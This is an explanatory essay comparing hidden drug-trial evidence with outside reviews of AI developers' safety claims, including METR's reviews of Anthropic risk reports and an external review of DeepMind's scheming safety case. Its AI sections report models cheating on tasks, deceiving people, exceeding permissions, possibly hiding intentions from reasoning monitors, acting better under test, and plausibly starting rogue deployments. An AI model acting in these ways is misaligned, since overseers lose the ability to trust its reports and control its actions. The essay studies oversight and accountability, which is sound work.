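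The median change was 19% where unpublished results made up more than half of the data, and 7% where they made up less. A large share of unpublished data is a warning sign that reviewers can often see in advance, and it was visible for both reboxetine and Tamiflu.

Hart's study was one of seven that Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017) reviewed in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*. The seven studies covered 187 meta-analyses. Two of the studies found significantly larger benefits in published data, one across several fields of medicine and the other only in obstetrics and gynaecology. The estimated exaggeration was larger in psychiatry, but too uncertain to be significant.

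Four of the studies recorded how often a pooled result gained or lost statistical significance depending on whether the analysts included the extra data.

| Study | Subject | Pooled results | Changes in significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAuley and colleagues (2000) | Various fields | 41 | 3 |
| Egger and colleagues (2003) | Various fields | 60 | 4 |
| Hart and colleagues (2012) | New drugs, benefits | 41 | 4 |
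| Golder and colleagues (2016) | Side effects | 20 | 4 |

That makes 15 changes in 162 results, or about 9%, and they went in both directions. In Golder's sample, three increases in risk became significant with the unpublished data and one stopped being significant.

Statistical significance is a crude measure of whether a conclusion has changed. Hart and colleagues report that in the published trials of eletriptan, a migraine drug, patients who took it were 7.9 times as likely to be free of pain after an hour as those given placebo. With the unpublished data included, the figure was 4.7. Both results are statistically significant, but the difference might matter to a patient choosing between treatments.

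The 9% is probably too low for trials that companies tried to keep secret. Much of the extra data in these studies came from conference abstracts, dissertations and similar sources, which reviewers had managed to find. Schmucker and colleagues acknowledge that if the searches missed many negative studies, their review understates the bias.

The most direct test would be to choose drugs at random, read their complete clinical study reports and see whether the conclusions hold. None of the four studies did this. Hart's team used the FDA's reviews, which rely on the companies' own analyses. The team could find missing numbers in them, but would have been unlikely to discover that a trial had never defined "pneumonia".

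### Studies that companies chose to send

Reviewers can also ask companies for unpublished evidence. The Drug Effectiveness Review Project, which American state Medicaid agencies set up to help them decide which drugs to cover, has done this since 2003. *A study of the value of requesting information from drug manufacturers* (McDonagh, Thakurta and Peterson, 2018) examined nine years of the replies, which the project calls dossiers, though they are much smaller than the regulatory dossiers described earlier. The project asked 120 manufacturers for evidence for 40 reviews, and 41 manufacturers sent something.

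The dossiers altered the conclusions of 15 of the 40 reviews, or 38%. This is much higher than the 9% above, but it measures something different. Most of the influential studies filled a gap, for example by providing the first evidence on a drug in children, which let the reviewers draw a conclusion where they previously had none. A company's study contradicted the other evidence in only two reviews.

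Of the 25 unpublished studies that influenced a conclusion, 13 (52%) favoured the drug of the company that sent them, 2 favoured a competitor and 10 found no difference. Turner's findings would suggest the opposite, since most of the trials that companies leave unpublished are disappointing.

The most likely explanation is that the companies chose what to send. If the company in the invented example at the start had published none of its four trials and sent a reviewer only the favourable ones, A and B, the reviewer would have found that unpublished evidence favoured the drug. A company with only bad results could decline to reply, as most companies did. McDonagh and colleagues say that the selection may have been biased, and that some of the studies may have been good ones on their way to publication.

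They found some evidence against selection. For the most recent reviews, they checked the dossiers against the American trial registry, and the only missing studies were a few on hepatitis C that the companies may have thought were not wanted. That check could not reveal unregistered trials and did not cover the earlier reviews.

Which way unpublished evidence moves a conclusion therefore depends partly on who selects the evidence. A reviewer who receives many confidential files, but not the complete list of trials that IQWiG insists on, may be worse informed than before, because the reviewer can mistake them for full access.

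### Two teams with the same data

In 2011 the American medical device maker Medtronic agreed to hand over all its data on rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein. Surgeons use it in spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, as an alternative to bone taken from the patient's hip. Critics of the published trials had raised concerns about side effects, including cancer.

Medtronic gave the data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which passed them to two teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. The teams had the same questions, funding and deadline, and each received the individual participant data for 17 trials with 2,091 patients. Neither knew what the other was doing. They published their reviews together in June 2013. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) later compared the results in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*.

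| Risk ratio, rhBMP-2 compared with control | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for surgery from the front, 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) from the back |
| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York reported that the protein improved fusion, while Oregon found no consistent difference, although their estimates are close. They grouped the operations differently, and both choices are defensible. York pooled all types, which gave it more patients and a narrower confidence interval. Oregon analysed each type separately because the operations carry different risks.

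The Oregon and York teams also disagreed less about cancer than it appears. Oregon found a significant increase at 24 months, a time point for which York gave no figure, but neither team found a significant increase at 48 months. The cases were few and of different types, and both teams treated the risk as unproven.

The York team concluded that the protein reduced pain too little to matter to patients. The Oregon team concluded in *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion* (Fu, Selph and colleagues, 2013) that it had "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft". Christine Laine, editor of the journal that published both reviews, wrote that such similar conclusions from two independent teams should temper enthusiasm for the product, according to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review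 finds* (2013).

Full access made a difference here. Fu and colleagues thought earlier disclosure would have informed doctors better than the original articles had. But full access did not produce a scandal on the scale of Tamiflu or settle whether the protein causes cancer. The trials had recorded harms poorly, and the people who assessed the results knew which treatment each patient had received, faults that reading more of the files cannot correct.

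### Time, mistakes and unused data

The Yale project went smoothly because the company cooperated, but it still took 18 months from data transfer to publication. The Tamiflu and Study 329 teams needed far more effort per trial. Sorting through company dossiers was simpler, but it also produced little for the hours spent. McDonagh and colleagues received 7,360 studies and used 160, about four per review, although they considered the workload manageable.

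The FDA's reviews are free to download but awkward to use. Hart and colleagues had to leave out some meta-analyses because the reviews gave averages without a measure of how much patients' results varied, or gave changes in a score without the starting values. Some passages were blacked out, and the layout differed from drug to drug.

Schmucker and colleagues advise reviewers to weigh the time and money needed to obtain unpublished data, since most meta-analyses would change little. They recommend that reviewers with limited resources at least search trial registries and regulators' websites. This is sensible for routine reviews, but it would be a poor rule for a drug that a government is about to stockpile. A few months of work costs very little compared with a purchase of hundreds of millions of pounds, so it is worth doing even if the chance of a different answer is only one in ten.

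Re-analysts also make choices that affect their conclusions. The York and Oregon teams differed over how to group operations, and the Tamiflu reviewers' ratings of bias depended heavily on how they treated missing details. A second team working with the same data can show how much such choices matter, but few reviews have a second team.

The abstract of McDonagh's paper misreports two of its results. It states that 54% of the unpublished studies influenced conclusions in favour of the manufacturer's drug. The paper's tables show that 54% (25 of 46) influenced a conclusion in any direction, and only 13 of those 25 favoured the manufacturer. The abstract also states that 42% of reviews had altered conclusions, but the correct figure is 38% (15 of 40). Neither error looks deliberate, and readers could find both because the tables were public.

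Academic reviewers campaigned for access to EMA documents, but drug companies, lawyers and consultants have made most of the requests. Ferran and Nevitt examined figures that the EMA released in 2016 and found that these groups had made 76% of requests, while universities, patients, journalists and other non-commercial users had made about 19%. The non-commercial users received slightly more than half of the pages, probably because they were more likely to ask for long trial reports. The figures cover all types of EMA document, so they do not show how many people requested clinical study reports or what they did with them.

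## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' unpublished safety evidence

AI developers, like drug companies, publish short accounts of much larger bodies of evidence. With most major releases they issue a model report, also called a system card or model card, which describes their safety tests and the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also writes risk reports, in which it makes a case for how much danger its models pose. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

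The developers keep most of the underlying material private, such as test transcripts, training details, records of how their own staff use the models, and internal surveys. They also cut passages from the documents they publish. Anthropic, for example, removed an entire appendix, including its title, from its February 2026 Risk Report.

Since 2025, a few outsiders have reviewed this evidence. Some used only public documents, while others saw private material that a developer agreed to show them.

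### Gaps in the public test reports

Developers test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what a company should disclose about these tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers how clearly a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

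Three of the checklist's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), then applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and that no report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of the prompts and tools testers used to get the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

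Some omissions affect how a reader would interpret the results. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of at least one test, so the comparison somewhat favors the model.

OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments when they had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but few readers would have guessed that the easier format could hide an improvement. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when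 OpenAI wrote its report.

The companies did not choose these reviewers, who sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment and made the final judgements themselves. The reviewers graded finished reports against their own checklist, which did not exist when the companies wrote the reports, so the results show what was missing in spring 2025, not that anyone broke a rule. The reviewers' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

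### A safety case reviewed from outside

In its safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

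Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined this argument on their own initiative in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. A DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft, but the reviewers saw no private evidence.

They doubted the first step because people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The second example is weaker because the loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, but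 they show that a single harmful change can get past ordinary checks.

On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these skills on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use.

Many of their other objections concerned missing information. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It had applied the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it as a research exercise. They judged it as the basis for a decision, which was too high a standard if it was an exercise.

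This was a first response to a published argument, and there was no second round in which DeepMind might have revised it. Barrett and colleagues point out that reviewers in closer contact with the company could have asked for the missing analysis at the start. Barrett's team could find weak reasoning in the public text but had no way to discover that a factual statement was wrong.

### METR's first review of a risk report

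Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had asked for the review as a trial of a possible future accountability process (Anthropic 2025). Little depended on the outcome, because Anthropic had already decided the model was not capable enough to require such a report under the company's safety policy.

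METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material METR received: the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the model had no important abilities unknown to METR. It could not publish the answers. To check them, METR arranged private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one by the time it finished the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

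METR found the redactions small and reasonable, since the missing details about training could have helped competitors. Only two affected its assessment, one about how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model and the other about how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR could not verify the computing estimates itself.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but doubted part of the argument. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic argued that the model could not hide bad intentions during complex tasks without planning the deception in that text. METR replied that not mentioning a goal might take no planning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out.

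It therefore mattered whether Anthropic had put this kind of pressure on the model. The company first said the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published more about the issue in another model's system card. Readers of the public report could not have caught this error.

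METR raised 23 issues in an earlier version of its review and 12 in the final version, some of them new. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again gave METR the full text. Anthropic planned to ask every reviewer, internal or external, to comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found five redacted passages. METR thought one contained some information that Anthropic could have published with little downside, but the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

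Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions led METR to drop three objections and reduce the severity of a fourth. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

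METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied this enough. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

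The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR would have been less confident without that evidence.

Anthropic could redact confidential material from METR's review or veto its publication. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. Anthropic also revised its report, which let METR remove two significant and six minor issues. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that people read the first review, because it covers the report Anthropic originally submitted.

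### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, in May 2026, was its most critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger that models could automate AI research. This might lead to still more powerful models being developed faster than anyone could manage the risks. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such research.

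Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests no longer measured its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees initially gave worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

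| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains the discrepancy in the last row. One of the five people never directly told Anthropic that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and explained to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

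METR had made the same mistake two months earlier, in its March review. Despite having access to private documents, it repeated an error in Anthropic's summary and wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only after Anthropic shared details of the follow-up, and even then it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The miscount makes little difference to the total, and METR had more serious objections to the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible, so even 16 sincere answers in that box would not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

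Anthropic's survey method may also have encouraged reassuring answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the results to help rule the capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but someone who had underestimated the model would not have had the same chance to reconsider. METR had also learned from its own trials with software developers to distrust people's estimates of how much AI affects their work.

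A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. It nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this and because nobody had credibly reported in the months since release that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about the model, and Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but much of the evidence did not exist when the company published its conclusion in February.

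Anthropic again had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements.

### Four companies at once

Most of the detailed reviews concern Anthropic, but other developers have also let METR examine their work. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with what OpenAI had done about them. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

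For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assembled its own evidence instead of checking a company's written argument. According to the report, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used the models and incidents in which models had misbehaved. METR looked at everything a company was running at a given time, whereas most risk assessments examine one model when it is released.

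Its main question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

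It also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. It reported no known case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

These findings are compatible with METR's agreement two months earlier that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. They sound more alarming, but an unauthorised deployment that a company can quickly shut down is far from a catastrophe.

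METR, writing for its donors, calls the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. The access was in fact unusually broad, but the report covers only developers that agreed to take part. METR also prepared a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it on the agreements. The progress report does not mention any changes the companies made in response.

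### A Claude model reviews its developer

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published another Risk Report, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also tried a new kind of reviewer, one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew.

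The model's review begins by acknowledging the conflict of interest and describes the draft as candid and largely faithful. It also contains three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may do better on it than its real abilities or behaviour would justify.
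- Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. The review argued that the company could have published a less specific version.

The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about raising the risk level. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it released the report anyway.

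Anthropic chose this reviewer, trained it and decided what to publish. A Claude model may also share the faults the report was supposed to assess, so its approval is weak evidence. Its criticisms are more credible because they run against the company's interest and the model could search records that METR's earlier reviewers had to request. But nobody outside the company can judge whether the redacted incident was as important as the review claimed.

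The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not been running on conversations between its models and outside contractors. A search of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". METR's May review could not have caught this because it did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

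The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not done so for the August report. That same month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to have METR independently review several incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

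### The November 2026 assessments

METR then examined the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version, and the two differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly supports the public wording. METR calculated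 a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR also did a much larger study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

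METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the 1.9 figure would put AI's own contribution at about 1.7, so Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Publication terms have varied by project. For a shorter evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the November documents, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

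METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible because the evidence concerned how to do AI research faster, and METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they would need to see the evidence itself rather than a description of it.

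## Whether the lesson of the drug cases holds for AI safety claims

McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, justify it partly by pointing to the drug industry. Merck, they note, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. In steps, the argument from drugs to AI runs as follows:

1. Companies write the summaries of their own safety evidence, and they benefit when the summaries are favourable.
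2. In medicine, such summaries have misstated the evidence.
3. Outsiders who read the full record found the errors.
4. People who already had the record did not correct the errors publicly.
5. Therefore outsiders should be able to read the full record behind AI developers' safety claims.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that AI evidence is similar enough to drug evidence for the same errors to be likely and the same remedy to work.

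### Whether the premises hold

AI developers write their own reports, and they sell the models that the reports describe. They also have some reason to disclose dangers, because a developer that plays one down may face lawsuits later. But drug companies faced lawsuits too, and GSK's $3 billion settlement came 11 years after the article on Study 329. A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not show that they are wrong.

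Misleading summaries in medicine are well documented but not typical. Adding missing results changed the statistical significance of only about 9% of pooled estimates. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, because outsiders have reviewed only a handful of documents. METR found several errors in Anthropic's reports but accepted the company's overall risk rating each time. So far, the AI reviews look more like the case of mirtazapine, whose withheld trials supported the drug, than that of reboxetine.

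Outsiders often needed much less than the full record. Keiji Hayashi needed only Kaiser's paper and its sources, and the protocol of Study 329 was enough to expose the added outcomes. But the doubts about pneumonia came from blank case report forms, and the chlorpyrifos finding required measurements of individual rats. Nobody could have known beforehand which document would matter, and that is a strong reason to ask for all of them.

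The weakest claim is that insiders stayed silent. The FDA put its doubts about Tamiflu on the label and refused to approve reboxetine, but few doctors elsewhere noticed. The EMA had never asked for most of the full Tamiflu reports. In AI, developers' staff and a few invited reviewers hold most of the evidence, and some of them have publicly corrected errors. METR reported the miscounted survey answer, and Anthropic disclosed that some of its biological weapons filters had been off. That is a better record than Roche's, though nearly all of it comes from one company.

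### Drug failures and their AI counterparts

Some of the failures in the drug cases have already occurred in AI safety evidence, while others are only possible.

| Failure in a drug or pesticide case | AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished trials (reboxetine) | A developer leaves out danger tests with worrying results | Possible |
| Outcomes that were not in the protocol (Study 329) | A developer rewrites a danger threshold to suit a model's results | Rewritten thresholds documented, the motive only possible |
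| Suicidal behaviour coded as "emotional lability" (Study 329) | Staff record misbehaviour under a milder name | Possible, though Anthropic did count a missing survey answer as a "no" |
| No definition of "pneumonia" (Tamiflu) | No definition of "severe harm" in a safety case | Documented |
| An average that hid a change in one brain region (chlorpyrifos) | A test format or comparison that hides a model's progress | Documented |
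| A laboratory that could not detect the effects of lead (chlorpyrifos) | Tests too weak to reveal a dangerous ability or hidden goal | Weak tests documented, a missed catastrophic danger only possible |

No outside review of AI safety claims has so far uncovered a suppressed danger test, but the reviewers would have had trouble finding one. Drug researchers can look for missing trials in public registries, but *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, lists no standard equivalent for AI.

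Related work contains warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model on tests of general ability and tuned the variants to particular tests. A company benefits from a high score on those tests, but from a low score on tests for dangerous capabilities. The same paper describes developers reporting results from the latter only for models with their safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards.

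Changing a test does not always make the results look better. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of a laboratory protocol test with open-ended questions, saying this made the test harder and more realistic. As with the extra outcomes in Study 329, readers need to know what changed and when before they can judge the reason for the change.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug cannot do. The closest precedent, which McCaslin and colleagues also mention, is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. An AI model could deceive testers without anyone at the company intending it, so an honest and complete report could still be wrong. To investigate this, outsiders would need the developer's documents and either the model itself or transcripts of its reasoning.

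### No standard report and no fixed protocol

Drug companies have followed the same outline for clinical study reports since 1995. When the Tamiflu reviewers received 3,200 pages, they could tell from the tables of contents that most of each report was missing. AI developers have no such outline. An outsider who asks a developer for "the full record" might mean test transcripts, training logs, staff messages or all of these, and could not easily tell whether the company had sent everything. McCaslin's checklist would help, but it covers only one kind of test.

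This objection is correct for now, though it is partly an argument for creating a standard. AI developers' closest equivalent to a trial protocol is a safety framework, in which a company states in advance which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. An outsider could compare those promises with what the company later did. Two studies suggest that the frameworks are not yet precise or stable enough for such a comparison.

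*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

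All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity. Many also reserved the right to act "as appropriate", and an outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to do whatever it considered appropriate. The scores measure published promises, and a company may do more in practice.

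Companies also revise their frameworks. In its February 2025 version, xAI promised that outside specialists would test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. By August, it said only that it "may" show such specialists unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as AI research running at twice the 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped the number and used "historical rates" as the comparison.

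Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this a reader would learn from the companies' own announcements. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the firmness of a promise or the consequence of a test result. Eight of the 12 revisions came with a changelog or announcement.

| Material changes in those eight revisions | Number | Share |
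|---|---|---|
| Clearly announced | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned only in general terms | 134 | 34% |
| Not mentioned | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. The other four revisions, all xAI's, came with no explanation and contained 88 material changes. Including them, companies gave no notice of 206 of 480 changes, or 43%.

Leaving aside newly added commitments, three quarters of the changes to the frameworks weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a promise. In its announcement, DeepMind described its revised danger levels as "sharpened", although it had removed the number from its threshold for AI research. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". It later kept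 only an optional provision for outside evaluation and did not mention the change in its 12-item changelog.

Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic as a better example because it explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. According to Zhu, that explanation left out 27 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards.

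The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Two Claude models agreed with Zhu about 94% of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to tell clear announcements from vague ones. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases alone, and Claude models did the first round of coding and the checks on it. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, so a second human coder would have been a useful check. Zhu does not conclude that anyone deliberately hid changes, and some of the weaker commitments may have been sensible corrections.

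Zhu could do this work because most versions of the frameworks are public, whereas drug companies kept their protocols confidential for decades. But AI companies replaced nine files without changing the web address or version number, and two of these replacements contained material changes. Anthropic also withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers cannot check its changelog against them.

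### What outsiders can learn by testing a model

Outsiders may need a company's records less to check AI safety claims than to check drug claims. Once a developer releases a model, they can run their own tests on it, as SecureBio did with its harder virology test, whereas nobody can repeat a finished drug trial with the same patients.

Such tests are much better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If each attempt to misuse a model has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testers therefore need about 3,000 attempts with no success to be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The physician's essay estimates that these attempts would cost about $3 billion if each represented a group with $1 million to spend. Cheaper tests can still be informative, but they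 depend on assumptions about how well the testers represent real attackers.

Outsiders also cannot test models they have no access to. A developer may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if it releases them at all. The public can normally test only a version with safeguards, which someone who stole the model could remove. Developers can give testers special access, as four did for METR, but those testers then need the company's permission, just as document reviewers do. Records of how a company trained and monitored a model also contain facts that no test of the finished model can recover, such as whether training had put pressure on Claude Opus 4 to hide bad intentions.

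### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Roche could have removed patients' names from its reports and left most of the evidence intact. Some AI evidence is harder to redact. A transcript showing that a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the instructions. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may later train models on them, even by accident. Other details could help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for its heavy redactions in METR's November 2026 study.

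This is a convincing objection to publishing everything, but outsiders could still be allowed to read it all. McCaslin's checklist provides for this by letting an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, vouch for sensitive details.

Under this compromise, sceptics cannot check the result, as happened when Roche shared its Tamiflu data with two Harvard academics but not with the Cochrane team. Confidential review is more convincing when the developer does not choose every reviewer and more than one team can see the evidence. It also helps if reviewers may say whether their conclusions depend on material they cannot publish, as METR could in November.

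### Slow reviews and fast releases

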